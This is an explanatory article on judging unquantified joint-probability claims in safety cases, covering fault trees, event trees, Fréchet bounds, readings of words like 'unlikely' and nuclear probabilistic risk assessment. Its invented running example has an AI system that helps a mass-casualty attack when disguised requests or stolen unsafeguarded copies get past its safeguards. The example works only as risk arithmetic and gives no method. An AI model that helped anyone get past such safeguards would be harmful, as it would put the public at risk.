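# Unquantified joint-probability claims in safety arguments

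## Safety arguments that rest on several things going wrong together

A joint-probability claim is about how likely several stated conditions are to all hold in the same case. Such claims appear in safety arguments whenever a disaster requires more than one failure, such as a main pump and its backup both failing. The author lists the conditions, observes that each is uncommon, and concludes that they are very unlikely to occur together. Often the author gives no number for the combination, which leaves the claim unquantified even if some of the individual conditions have numbers.

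Take an invented example. A company offers an AI system that can answer questions about biology and chemistry. The system contributes to a mass-casualty attack only if four conditions hold:

- A: someone seeks help with such an attack.
- B: the safeguards fail to stop the request.
- C: the help is good enough to fill the gaps in that person's knowledge.
- D: the person completes the physical work of making and using the weapon.

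Someone might argue from this list that the system is very unlikely ever to contribute to an attack, because few people want to carry one out, the safeguards stop most of those who try, the system's answers are patchy, and laboratory work is hard. Most readers will find this persuasive, and it may well be true, but the list does not show how unlikely such an attack is. When thousands of lives are at stake, the difference between one in a thousand and one in a million matters a good deal.

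### Safety cases and probabilistic risk assessment

Claims like this usually appear in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the formal practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965. It has since spread to cars, health care, high-rise buildings and AI. In the engineering tradition they describe, a team starts the safety case when it starts the design and keeps it current until the system goes out of service. They complain that work on AI safety cases mostly starts with a finished model and a decision about whether to release it.

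Evidence and argument are different parts of a safety case. A test in which the safeguards blocked 90 of 100 hostile requests is evidence about condition B. Inferring from four such findings that an attack is very unlikely is argument, and a joint-probability claim is an inference of this kind.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) is an early framework for applying the method to catastrophic risks from AI. Under its definition, the estimated probability that the AI systems cause a catastrophe during the period for which the company wants to run them should fall below an acceptable threshold, such as 0.1%. Developers split that overall claim into smaller ones about particular threats and parts of the system. They can choose whether to put probabilities on the smaller claims, but if they don't, they still have to explain why the total falls below the threshold.

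Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a way of doing that arithmetic. The analyst lists the ways a system can fail, estimates the probability of each and adds them up. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the first comprehensive PRA of American nuclear power plants in 1975. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) describes the method as a way to find out which accidents could happen, how probable each one is and how much harm it would do.

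The NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* describes the procedure, which begins with a disturbance such as a broken cooling pipe. Analysts estimate how often pipes of that size break. They then work out which combinations of further failures would damage the reactor core, calculate the likelihood of each combination, and add up the likelihoods of those that end in the same damage. Each such sequence or combination of conditions leading to the harm is a pathway. According to Siu and colleagues, the model of a typical plant can contain thousands or even millions of pathways to core damage.

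### Conditional probability and independence

A probability is a number from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain). A conditional probability is the probability of one condition given that others hold. It can differ a lot from the probability of that condition on its own, and counting people helps show the difference.

If 1,000 people seek help with an attack and the safeguards fail to stop 100 of them, then P(B given A), the probability that the safeguards fail given that someone seeks help, is 0.1. Fifty of the 1,000, or 5%, have the skill and equipment to finish the physical work. If getting past the safeguards has nothing to do with laboratory skill, then about five of the 100 who got through can finish the work. But a trained chemist, who can do the work, may also know how to phrase a request so that it looks like routine research. Perhaps 30 of the 50 skilled people are among the 100 who got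 through. Then 30% of those who got past the safeguards have the necessary skill, compared with 5% of everyone who tries.

Conditions are independent when learning that one holds doesn't change the probability of the others. The answer "five people" assumes that getting through and being skilled are independent, while the answer "thirty people" does not.

The chain rule gives the probability of a combination whether or not the conditions are independent. For three conditions:

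P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

A fourth condition adds a fourth factor, P(D given A and B and C). The conditions can go in any order, as long as each factor is conditional on all the conditions before it. If the conditions are independent, the joint probability is the product of their four separate probabilities.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that there is a 50% chance that one such person turns up in a given year and no chance of more than one, so P(A) is 0.5. The safeguards fail with probability 0.1, and once they have failed, the help is good enough with probability 0.2. The last factor is the 30% from the count above, assuming that good help makes no difference to who has the skill and that everyone with the skill goes through with it. The product is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.003, or 0.3% a year. An analyst who uses 5% for the last factor, because that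 is the share among everyone who tries, gets 0.0005, or 0.05% a year.

For a one-year deployment, the lower figure meets the 0.1% threshold that Clymer and colleagues give as an example, and the higher figure does not. The safeguards and the quality of the help are the same in both calculations. The calculations differ only in one conditional probability, which a verbal argument could have left unstated.

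### Fault trees and event trees

A fault tree is a standard engineering diagram that works back from a failure to the combinations of events that would produce it. Its branches meet at gates, such as AND and OR gates. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) illustrates the AND gate with a plant's on-site supply of direct current, which fails only if two diesel generators and a battery all fail. It illustrates the OR gate with a valve stuck closed, which can result from any one of a hardware fault, a human error or a test in progress.

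The four-condition example needs an AND gate at the top. Below it, condition B splits at an OR gate, because there is more than one way for safeguards to be of no use:

```
The AI system contributes to a mass-casualty attack
  AND
  |-- A   Someone seeks such help
  |-- B   The safeguards fail to stop it
  |       OR
  |       |-- B1  A disguised request gets through
  |       |-- B2  The person runs a stolen copy without safeguards
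  |-- C   The help is good enough
  |-- D   The person completes the physical work
```

The analyst multiplies probabilities at an AND gate, using the chain rule. At an OR gate, the analyst adds the probabilities of the inputs and subtracts the probability that both occur, because the sum counts those cases twice. If disguised requests succeed with probability 0.07, stolen copies account for another 0.03, and the two never occur together, B has the probability of 0.1 used above.

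Adding a condition under an AND gate never makes the harm more likely, but adding an alternative under an OR gate can. This tree has two pathways, one through B1 and one through B2. Engineers call a smallest combination of events that is enough to cause the failure a minimal cut set. An author who considers disguised requests but forgets stolen copies may reason correctly about the remaining pathway and still underestimate the probability of the attack. The NRC's *Fault tree* glossary entry describes the diagram as identifying all the pathways to a system failure. That is the aim, but Siu and colleagues concede that no practical method can guarantee that analysts have found every important scenario.

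A fault tree should also show when one failure depends on another. In some plants the first failure automatically switches in a standby unit, so the analyst has to study the second failure with that unit running. Vesely and colleagues therefore have the analyst write the second input as "B given the occurrence of A". When several inputs affect one another in this way, the "given" has to include all the preceding events. Dependence also matters in the AI example, because someone with a stolen copy can keep asking follow-up questions, which may make condition C much more likely on that pathway than on the other.

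An event tree is a diagram that works forward from a starting event through the success or failure of each later step. In a nuclear plant, according to the NRC's *Event tree* glossary entry, the steps are the responses of the plant's systems, and each sequence ends either in a safe recovery or in core damage. Here is the AI example in that form, with the made-up numbers:

```
A  Someone seeks help (0.5)
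|-- Safeguards stop the request (0.9) ........... no attack   0.450
|-- B  Safeguards fail (0.1)
    |-- Help is not good enough (0.8) ........... no attack   0.040
    |-- C  Help is good enough (0.2)
        |-- Person does not finish (0.7) ........ no attack   0.007
        |-- D  Person finishes (0.3) ............ attack      0.003
```

Each number in brackets after the first is a conditional probability, given everything above it on the same path. Siu and colleagues note that the event probabilities in their own small event tree also generally depend on preceding events. The probabilities of the four end points add up to 0.5, the probability that someone seeks help at all. "No attack" means no attack with the system's help, since someone the safeguards block may still find another source.

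### Three ways to leave the number out

Unquantified claims differ in how much their authors leave unstated, and it pays to keep three forms apart.

The barest form of the argument gives no numbers and does not assess each condition separately. It might be, for example, "an attack would require a motivated person, a failure of the safeguards, useful help and successful laboratory work, and it is very unlikely that all of these would coincide." A reader can check whether the list is right, but cannot tell which condition is mainly supposed to make an attack unlikely. The author may think the safeguards are excellent, or may think they are poor and be counting on the laboratory work being hard.

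Other authors describe in words how likely each condition is, but not how likely the conditions are to occur together. For example, an author might write, "Such people are rare, the safeguards seldom fail, good help is unlikely, and few people could do the work." This is more informative, since a reader who knows that the safeguards fail often can now object. But there is no rule for multiplying "rare" by "seldom", so each reader has to guess the combined probability, and the author can treat a conclusion such as "the risk is acceptable" as though it followed.

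In the version that looks most rigorous, the author gives a probability for each condition but doesn't address dependence between them. An example is "We estimate the probabilities of the four conditions at 50%, 10%, 20% and 5%." Almost any reader will multiply these and get 0.05%, but the wording leaves unclear what the 5% refers to. If it is the share of people who could finish the work among those who have already got past the safeguards and received good help, multiplying is correct. If it is the share among everyone who tries, multiplying is correct only if the conditions are independent, and in the example above the true figure was six times higher.

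### Why authors use the form

Breaking a disaster into conditions is reasonable because data on the whole event are missing, while single conditions can be studied. No developer can look up the yearly rate of mass-casualty attacks in which its newest model helped. Nuclear engineers face the same problem. Siu and colleagues write that PRA models generally deal with accidents too rare for accident statistics to validate the models, and that the NRC's confidence in them comes partly from data on smaller elements, such as the failure rate of a particular component. Vesely and colleagues similarly advise analysts calculating a failure probability to divide the system down to component failures for which they can get data.

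The difficulty remains even when a few real accidents have occurred. After the Fukushima reactor accidents of 2011, several researchers calculated accident rates directly from the worldwide record. Siu and colleagues object that this treats all plants as having the same design and operating conditions, when risk depends heavily on the details of each plant and operators have made major safety improvements over the years. A company that keeps replacing its AI models would have at least as much trouble relying on the record of its old ones.

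The individual conditions are easier to estimate, though some are harder than others. Testers can attack the safeguards and count how often they get through. To assess the quality of the help, Clymer and colleagues describe red teams (people who play the attacker) devising proxy tasks. A system that cannot do these tasks should not be able to carry out the dangerous strategies either. Researchers could also give novices a harmless laboratory task of similar difficulty and see how many finish. Condition A, the number of people who want to carry out such an attack and would turn to an AI system for help, is the hardest to estimate. An author may decline to give a figure for it because any figure would look more reliable than it is.

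Vague claims are also convenient because nobody can show that "very unlikely" was wrong by a factor of six. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that merely rubber-stamp a conclusion, and an unquantified claim about combined conditions works as well in those cases as in honest ones.

Dividing a safety argument into conditions is sound practice, and probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) begins in much the same way. But a PRA analyst then estimates the probability of each step given the steps before it, looks for problems that can disable several components at once, and adds up the probabilities of the pathways. An unquantified claim leaves out some or all of this work, which raises the question of what it can support as it stands and what must be added before it can support more. Part of the answer is mathematical, because the probabilities of the individual conditions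 limit the probability of the combination even when nobody knows how the conditions depend on one another.

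## What can be concluded when no numbers are given

Suppose each of the four conditions in the AI example has a 10% chance of holding in a given year, and nobody knows how they depend on one another. (B here means that the safeguards are weak enough for a serious request to get through, so it has a probability even in a year when nobody asks for help. C and D work the same way.) If the conditions are independent, the probability that all four hold is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. Without that assumption, the probability could be anything from zero to 10%.

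### The Fréchet bounds

These limits are an instance of the Fréchet bounds, which hold however the conditions depend on one another. *Extended Convolution Bounds on the Fréchet Problem* (2025) traces the general problem to work by Hoeffding in 1940 and Fréchet in 1951. For n conditions with probabilities p1 to pn, the bounds are:

max(0, p1 + ... + pn − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all n hold) ≤ min(p1, ..., pn)

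The joint probability is at most the smallest of the four individual probabilities. Any year in which all four conditions hold is also a year in which D holds, so they cannot all hold together more often than D holds. The same is true of A, B and C.

The lower bound comes from counting failures. If four conditions each hold in 95% of years, each fails in 5%, so at least one fails in no more than 20% of years and all four hold in at least 80%. With four conditions at 10%, the sum in the formula is 0.4 − 3, which is negative, so the lower bound is zero. For four conditions, the bound is above zero only when their probabilities average more than 75%. That seldom happens in arguments about disasters, but the bound matters when an argument combines several conditions that are each quite likely. For example, four steps at 90% each have at least a 60% chance of all happening.

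The individual probabilities alone are not enough to narrow these limits on the joint probability. If four conditions each hold in 100 out of 1,000 years, the joint probability is 10% when they all hold in the same 100 years, and zero when there is no year in which all four hold.

If at least one of the conditions is very unlikely, then it is also very unlikely that all of them hold together. This part of the verbal argument is valid even if the conditions aren't independent. But authors usually want to conclude that the combination is far less likely than the least likely condition, and that doesn't follow without some claim about how the conditions depend on each other.

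### A hidden shared factor

The joint probability reaches 10% only if the four conditions always coincide, which nobody believes, but a much weaker correlation can still raise it far above 1 in 10,000.

Suppose that in 5% of years a well-funded group with trained chemists is planning an attack. In those years each condition holds with probability 0.8. In all other years each holds with probability of about 0.063. Within either kind of year the conditions are independent. Each condition still averages 10%:

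0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.063 ≈ 0.10

The probability that all four hold is:

0.05 × 0.8⁴ + 0.95 × 0.063⁴ ≈ 0.0205

The probability that all four conditions coincide is about 2%, roughly 200 times what it would be if they were independent. Almost all of it comes from the 5% of years in which the group is active. In other years the probability is about 1 in 63,000, so an analyst who studied only those years would find nothing alarming.

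The discrepancy grows with the number of conditions:

| Conditions that must all hold | If independent | With the shared factor | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1% | 3.6% | 3.6 |
| Three | 0.1% | 2.6% | 26 |
| Four | 0.01% | 2.0% | 205 |

Checking the conditions two at a time can understate the effect of their dependence. Any two coincide between three and four times as often as independence predicts. Under independence, the third and fourth conditions would each cut the probability tenfold, but here they barely reduce it because they usually hold in the dangerous years as well.

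The effect doesn't depend on the factor being common or very strong. If the group is active in only 1% of years, and each condition still averages 10%, the joint probability is about 0.4%, or 42 times the figure under independence. If the group is active in 5% of years but each condition then holds with probability 0.5, it is about 0.3%. An argument could therefore be right about each of the four conditions and still be badly wrong about their joint probability. Engineers' models of common-cause failure deal with the same problem in equipment.

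### What readers take "unlikely" to mean

In a purely verbal claim, readers also have to supply the single probabilities, and they supply very different ones.

In March 1951, an American National Intelligence Estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he meant odds of about 65/35 in favour of an attack, but the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff had read the phrase as much lower odds. Kent then asked his colleagues on the Board of National Estimates, who had agreed to the wording, what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20/80 to 80/20. Kent later drew up a chart matching a few phrases to odds, and told readers that "unlikely" meant about a one in four chance.

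"Serious possibility" may be an unusually ambiguous phrase. Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, surveyed 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers, who matched 41 expressions to probabilities in steps of ten points. They agreed fairly well on "unlikely". The most common answer was 20%, and about 80% of each group chose a figure within ten points of it. However, the form had no options between 0 and 10%, so the survey could not show whether anyone uses the word for a chance of one in a thousand.

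Research on climate reports found less agreement. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defines "unlikely" as below 33% and "very unlikely" as below 10%. For *Improving Communication of Uncertainty* (2009), Budescu, Broomell and Por gave people sentences from the panel's 2007 report and asked what probabilities the phrases conveyed. The answers departed significantly from the definitions, even among people who had the definitions available. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a later survey that collected almost 11,000 valid responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. Participants read eight sentences and gave a best estimate of the probability each conveyed, with lower and upper limits. In every sample, they read the phrases as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, so they took "very unlikely" to mean a higher probability than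 the panel did.

Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, used the American answers from that survey to find the range of probabilities that each phrase fits better than neighbouring phrases do. "Very unlikely" covered 0 to 15%, and "unlikely" covered 15% to either 40% or 45%, depending on the method. They also asked Canadian military intelligence analysts to rate how well different percentages matched each phrase. For "very unlikely", the best match averaged 25.5%, with a standard deviation of 26 points, so these professionals disagreed widely, though the sample was small, with 32 answers for that phrase.

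Context also affects how people interpret these phrases. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested 924 people, about half of them Australian, on sentences from US intelligence reports. Participants' best estimates for "unlikely" averaged 29% when they read it in a sentence and 22% when they saw the phrase alone. Wintle and colleagues contrast this with an average of 44% in one of the climate studies by Budescu's group. Best estimates for "unlikely" and "very unlikely" both had standard deviations of about 21 points, compared with 13 for "likely" and "very likely". Printing the official range in brackets after the phrase raised the average overlap between participants' ranges and the official ones to 66%, from 32% with no guidance. A link to a table of definitions helped much less, partly because fewer than half of the participants who had the link clicked on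 it.

The official scales disagree with one another as well:

| Source | "Very unlikely" | "Unlikely" |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC definition | under 10% | under 33% |
| US intelligence scale, in Ho and colleagues | 5–20% | 20–45% |
| UK Defence Intelligence scale, in Ho and colleagues | under 10% ("highly unlikely") | 15–20% |
| US public, best-fitting range (Ho and colleagues) | 0–15% | 15–40% or 15–45% |
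| Canadian analysts, average (Ho and colleagues) | 25.5% | 36.5% |
| US analysts, commonest answer (Wark) | – | 20% |

Averaging many such studies, *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) puts "very unlikely" at about 12% and "unlikely" at about 20%.

However, the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* cites experiments in which people most often used "unlikely" and "improbable" for outcomes that never occur, such as an exam grade that no student has obtained. These participants picked an outcome to fit the word, whereas the others turned the word into a number. Still, this suggests that one reader could take a sentence to mean a one in five chance while another takes the same sentence to mean that something won't happen.

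None of these scales suits catastrophic risk very well. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* describes them as typically having five to nine steps, spread symmetrically between impossible and certain. The lowest phrase in the IPCC's list, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything under 1%, so it applies equally to events with probabilities of one in 200 and one in a million.

### Carrying the words through the arithmetic

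Suppose an author calls each of the four conditions in a safety argument "unlikely" and gives no numbers. Ho and colleagues found a range of 15% to 45% for how the US public interprets that word. Assuming independence, a reader at the bottom of the range gets a joint probability of 0.15⁴, or about 0.05%, while a reader at the top gets 0.45⁴, or about 4.1%. Their estimates differ by a factor of 3 for each condition but by a factor of 81 for the conclusion, because multiplying the four probabilities also multiplies the disagreement.

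The difference is enough to change a decision under the 0.1% threshold from Clymer and colleagues. Readers who take "unlikely" to mean 15% would conclude that the system passes, while those who take it to mean 20%, the most common answer in Wark's survey, would get 0.16% and conclude that it fails.

"Very unlikely" implies smaller probabilities, but its range is wider in relative terms, since 1% and 15% are both acceptable readings. If four independent conditions each have a probability of 1%, their joint probability is one in 100 million. At 15% each, it is about one in 2,000, which is more than 50,000 times higher.

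All of this still assumes independence. If the dependence is unknown, the Fréchet bounds apply, and the results are much wider:

| Wording used for all four conditions | Reading of each | Joint probability if independent | Joint probability if dependence is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Very unlikely" | 1–15% | 0.000001–0.05% | 0–15% |
| "Unlikely" | 15–45% | 0.05–4.1% | 0–45% |

The last column shows what can be concluded from the wording alone. Concluding that the probability is smaller requires information that the sentence doesn't contain.

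### Long lists and rare conditions

Adding a condition to a list lowers the guaranteed upper bound on the joint probability only if the new condition is less likely than every condition already there. If the conditions are independent, a list of ten should be far more reassuring than a list of four, because ten conditions at 10% each have a joint probability of one in ten billion. Without that assumption, the guaranteed upper bound is 10% however many such conditions are listed. Splitting "the person completes the physical work" into buying materials, making the agent and releasing it may make an analysis clearer, but it doesn't make the attack less likely.

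On the other hand, a single condition can be enough to support the whole claim. If D has a probability of at most 0.05% a year, so does the attack, even if the safeguards are useless and thousands of people ask for help. The author could then drop the estimates for A, B and C, which may be poor anyway, and put all the effort into defending the bound on D.

The number has to be well supported, though, and supporting a small probability takes many tests. Testers need to send a system about 3,000 hostile requests, with none getting through, to say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 0.1%. This result assumes the tests are independent and applies only to requests like the ones tried. The rate is also per request, so if attackers make 500 serious requests in a year, a failure rate of 0.1% could mean up to a 50% chance that at least one gets through. The upper bound holds only when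 all the probabilities refer to the same case, such as the same year of deployment.

The rare condition must also be part of every pathway. In the AI example, showing that disguised requests almost never succeed puts a tight limit on the probability of that pathway but doesn't limit the probability of the pathway through a stolen copy. An analyst who doesn't know how the conditions depend on each other can bound the total by adding the smallest probability from each pathway.

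### Probability bounds analysis

Analysts often have a range for each probability and only partial knowledge of how the events depend on each other. Probability bounds analysis, which Scott Ferson and his colleagues did much to develop, is the formal method for calculating with both. The analyst enters what the evidence supports about each input and calculates the limits within which the joint probability must lie.

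For a handful of yes-or-no conditions, this takes only a few lines. Suppose the probability ranges for A, B, C and D are 20–50%, 5–10%, 10–30% and 5–30%. If the conditions are assumed to be independent, multiplying the four low ends and then the four high ends gives a joint probability of 0.005% to 0.45%. If their dependence is unknown, the joint probability could be anywhere from 0 to 10%, because its upper limit is the smallest of the high ends.

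Partial knowledge of the dependence gives a limit in between. *Marginal and dependence uncertainty* (2017) discusses "improved" Fréchet bounds, which apply when some of the dependence is known. In the AI example, suppose tests show that when the safeguards fail, the help is good enough at most 30% of the time. Then the probability that B and C occur together is at most 10% × 30% = 3%, and the same limit applies to the attack. If the analyst can also show that at most 30% of people who get good help finish the work, the limit falls to 0.9%. The analyst can multiply in this way for each conditional probability they can defend.

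Many risk models contain quantities that can take a whole range of values, such as a cost or a survival time. For these the analyst uses a probability box, or p-box, which is a pair of curves. Each curve gives the probability that the quantity is below any chosen value, and the true curve lies somewhere between them. Iskandar (2026), in *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models*, sets out a way to combine p-boxes when the dependence between them is uncertain:

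1. Cut each p-box into slices of known probability, with a range of values for each slice.
2. Combine one slice from each input, and find the lowest and highest results that the risk model can produce within that combination.
3. Assign a probability to each combination. Under independence this is the product of the slices' probabilities. If the dependence is unknown, search through every assignment that leaves the probabilities of the separate slices unchanged, and keep the most extreme results.

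Changing the dependence between inputs changes how often particular values occur together, but not what the analyst believes about any single input. In Iskandar's illustrative model, analyses that ignored or simplified dependence gave narrower ranges of plausible outcomes. He remarks that many applications of the method assume independence and that this assumption is rarely scrutinized, so using bounds for the inputs does not protect an analyst from the problem.

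The bounds can be too wide to use. A regulator who hears "between 0 and 10%" has learned little, and the top of the range may describe a scenario that nobody believes. An author with good reasons to rule out strong dependence should use them to narrow the range and include them in the safety case, where a reviewer can examine them. Multiplying the individual probabilities as if they were independent replaces the range with a single figure without adding any evidence.

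### When independence is the cautious assumption

Dependence can also make a disaster less likely. Conditions are negatively dependent when one of them holding makes the others less probable. In the extreme case, they exclude each other. A valve can't be stuck open and stuck closed at once, for example, so the probability of both is zero, whatever their separate probabilities. Multiplying the separate probabilities of negatively dependent conditions overstates the risk, so assuming independence is cautious.

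The AI example could involve some negative dependence. Suppose that of 1,000 people who want to carry out an attack, 500 would turn to an AI system and 100 could finish the physical work. If these were independent, 50 people would be in both groups. But skilled people need less help, so perhaps only 20 of the 100 would ask for it. Multiplying the two probabilities then gives 5%, while the true joint probability is 2%.

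Checking conditions in pairs isn't enough when there are more than two. When two fair coins are tossed, any two of these three events are independent: the first coin lands heads, the second lands heads, and the two coins match. Multiplying all three probabilities gives one in eight, but the coins always match when both land heads, so the true probability of all three events is one in four. Multiplying along a whole chain is safe if each condition is no more likely given all the earlier ones than it is on its own.

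The AI example would probably fail that test at some step. Skilled people may be less likely to ask for help, but those who do ask may disguise their requests better, and they need less help from the system. The first effect lowers the joint probability, and the other two raise it. An author who can point to only the first has no grounds for calling the product a cautious estimate.

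## How probabilistic risk assessment calculates combined failures

A small hypothetical plant illustrates how analysts carry out a probabilistic risk assessment. Its reactor needs cooling water even after shutdown. An electric pump and a steam-driven pump can each supply enough, and both draw water from the same tank through the same valve. The electric pump runs on grid power, with a diesel generator as backup. When needed, the valve sticks shut with probability 0.002, the electric pump breaks down with probability 0.01, the steam pump with probability 0.02, and the diesel generator with probability 0.05.

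### From starting events to minimal cut sets

The analyst first defines the end state, here damage to the reactor core. The definition has to be exact because it only makes sense to add up pathways that lead to the same harm. The analyst then lists the starting events, which for this plant are two: a grid failure, about once in ten years, and a large pipe break, about once in a thousand years.

Each starting event gets its own event tree. This is the one for a grid failure, with yearly frequencies on the right:

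```
Grid power fails (0.1 a year)
|-- Valve sticks shut (0.002) .................. core damage   0.000200
|-- Valve opens (0.998)
    |-- Electric pump runs (0.9405) ............ safe          0.093862
    |-- Electric pump does not run (0.0595)
        |-- Steam pump runs (0.98) ............. safe          0.005819
        |-- Steam pump fails (0.02) ............ core damage   0.000119
```

The figure of 0.0595 comes from a fault tree. With the grid down, the electric pump does not run if it breaks down or the diesel fails, so the probability that it does not run is 0.01 + 0.05 − 0.0005. EDF Energy, a power company, likewise uses fault trees in its analysis of a reactor to calculate the probability that a system fails, and event trees to calculate the frequency of core damage from each starting event.

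The pipe break needs a separate tree because the same equipment behaves differently after it. The break lets the steam escape, so the steam pump cannot run and its failure probability rises from 0.02 to 1. The grid still supplies power, so the diesel no longer matters. An analyst who used 0.02 here would underestimate the probability that both pumps fail by a factor of 50.

The analyst then combines the trees and reduces them to minimal cut sets, by deleting every combination that contains a smaller one that is already sufficient. "The valve sticks and the steam pump fails" drops out, for example, because a stuck valve is enough by itself. Five combinations remain:

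| Starting event | Further failures needed | Calculation | Per million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid failure | Valve | 0.1 × 0.002 | 200 |
| Grid failure | Diesel and steam pump | 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.02 | 100 |
| Grid failure | Electric pump and steam pump | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.02 | 20 |
| Pipe break | Electric pump | 0.001 × 0.01 | 10 |
| Pipe break | Valve | 0.001 × 0.002 | 2 |
| **Total** | | | **332** |

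Without this reduction, an analyst can easily multiply the failure probabilities of two systems that share a part. After a grid failure, including cases where the valve fails, the electric pump delivers no water 6.1% of the time and the steam pump delivers none 2.2% of the time. Multiplying these gives 0.13%, but the true probability of losing both is 0.32%, because the same valve feeds both pumps.

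*An introduction to fault tree analysis* classes minimal cut sets as the qualitative result of the method. An analyst can find them before assigning any probabilities, and they show that after a grid failure, the valve is the only part whose failure alone would stop the cooling. An author without data could therefore still publish the cut sets, and readers would learn more from them than from the words "very unlikely".

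The trees simplify the plant. Each branch has two outcomes, but a real valve can also leak, and fires vary in size and duration. Analysts have to decide how severe a partial failure must be to count as a failure.

### Adding up the pathways

The plant suffers core damage about 332 times in a million years, a probability of about one in 3,000 each year. (The exact figure is 331, because addition counts a few cases twice, such as when the valve sticks and both pumps fail.) A claim that the plant is safe is a claim about this total. A true statement that a pipe break and a stuck valve occur together only twice in a million years describes less than 1% of the risk.

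The more pathways to an accident a plant has, the more the total probability exceeds that of any single pathway. A plant with a thousand cut sets, each with a probability of one in a million a year, has a total accident probability of about one in a thousand a year. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) compares rare accidents to hands of bridge. There are about 635 billion possible hands, all equally likely, so each one is extremely unlikely, yet every player is dealt one of them. In the same way, an accident can follow an extremely unlikely sequence of events even when an accident of some kind was not extremely unlikely.

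A verbal argument that one pathway is very unlikely therefore limits only that pathway's contribution to the total probability of failure. Unless all the pathways depend on the same rare condition, the author also needs to know roughly how many others there are and how likely they are.

Lewis and colleagues estimate that a real plant may have billions of possible paths through its logic, so analysts discard cut sets whose probability falls below a cut-off. In the small plant, a cut-off of five per million years removes the last row and 0.6% of the total. In a large model, the discarded sets can add up. A million of them, averaging one in two billion a year each, would contribute one in 2,000 a year, more than the whole risk of the small plant. Analysts can test for this by lowering the cut-off and checking whether the total changes.

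That test doesn't help if the discarded probabilities were wrong. Four failures that each have a probability of one in 100 have a joint probability of one in 100 million if they are independent, so a cut-off of one in ten million removes the combination. If a single fire can cause all four, the true probability may be thousands of times higher, but the combination is no longer in the model for anyone to notice. Analysts need to account for dependence before they discard any combinations.

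### When several parts share one uncertain estimate

So far the calculation has treated each failure probability as known. In practice, analysts have estimates with wide ranges, and they often use one estimate for all parts of the same type. George Apostolakis and Stan Kaplan showed in 1981 that sharing an uncertain estimate creates another kind of dependence, which engineers call the state-of-knowledge correlation.

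Suppose an accident requires two valves of the same model to fail, and nothing physical connects them. The analyst has little data, and thinks there is a 90% chance that valves of this model fail 0.1% of the time and a 10% chance that they fail 9.1% of the time. The average is 1%. Multiplying 1% by 1% gives one in 10,000. But if the model is bad, then both valves are bad, so the analyst should square each possible value before averaging:

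0.9 × 0.001² + 0.1 × 0.091² ≈ 0.00083

The result is about eight times the product of the averages, and nearly all of it comes from the 10% chance that the model is bad.

Analysts usually describe this uncertainty with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the failure probability p follows a bell curve. High values then form a long tail. They state its width as an error factor, which is the 95th percentile divided by the median. An error factor of 10 means that the logarithm has a standard deviation σ of about 1.40 (the natural logarithm of 10, divided by 1.645). For two parts that share the estimate:

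mean of p² ÷ (mean of p)² = exp(σ²) ≈ 7.1

The joint probability is therefore about seven times the product of the two means. For three parts, the ratio is exp(3σ²), or about 360. The ratio is small when analysts know the failure rate well. With an error factor of 3, it is about 1.6 for two parts.

Analysts who use simulation can easily correct this error by drawing one random value for each type of part and using it for every part of that type. They then calculate the total risk, repeat the process many times, and average the results. Drawing a separate value for each part would reintroduce the error.

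The arithmetic is the same as in the AI example with the hidden shared factor, except that here the shared factor is the analyst's uncertainty about how reliable that valve model is. Moving the two valves to different buildings would not reduce this uncertainty, but testing more valves of that model would. Physical causes that can disable both valves at once raise the joint probability further.

### How the Reactor Safety Study combined failures

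The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400, was the first comprehensive assessment of American nuclear plants. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, directed the study, which took 60 people three years and cost about four million dollars. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Rasmussen believed he could estimate the overall risk by adding up the probabilities of a great many chains of component failures. Earlier attempts to estimate accident probabilities had produced very inconsistent results, and one official, Stephen Hanauer, wondered whether they dared attempt such a study before they knew how to do it.

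In conventional safety analysis, engineers specified enough backup equipment to guarantee a minimum level of operation and did not consider the total failure of the safety systems any further. This amounts to an unquantified joint-probability claim, since it assumes that the main equipment and all its backups will not fail together. An appendix to the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* describes the new probabilistic approach as treating all failures as possible and assigning probabilities to them.

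The study put the probability of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, uncertain by a factor of five in either direction. Its executive summary concluded that fires, dam failures, air crashes and other hazards were about 10,000 times more likely to kill large numbers of people than 100 nuclear plants were.

The weakest part of the calculation concerned failures that might not be independent. In one case, Rasmussen's team needed the probability that three neighbouring control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction, would all fail to go in. The probability for a single rod was about one in 10,000. The team worked out two extremes and took a value in between:

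- If the rods fail independently, the probability is one in 10,000 cubed, or one in a trillion.
- If one failure in every hundred disables all the rods, the probability is 1% of one in 10,000, or one in a million.
- The square root of the product of these two figures is one in a billion, which the team used as its estimate.

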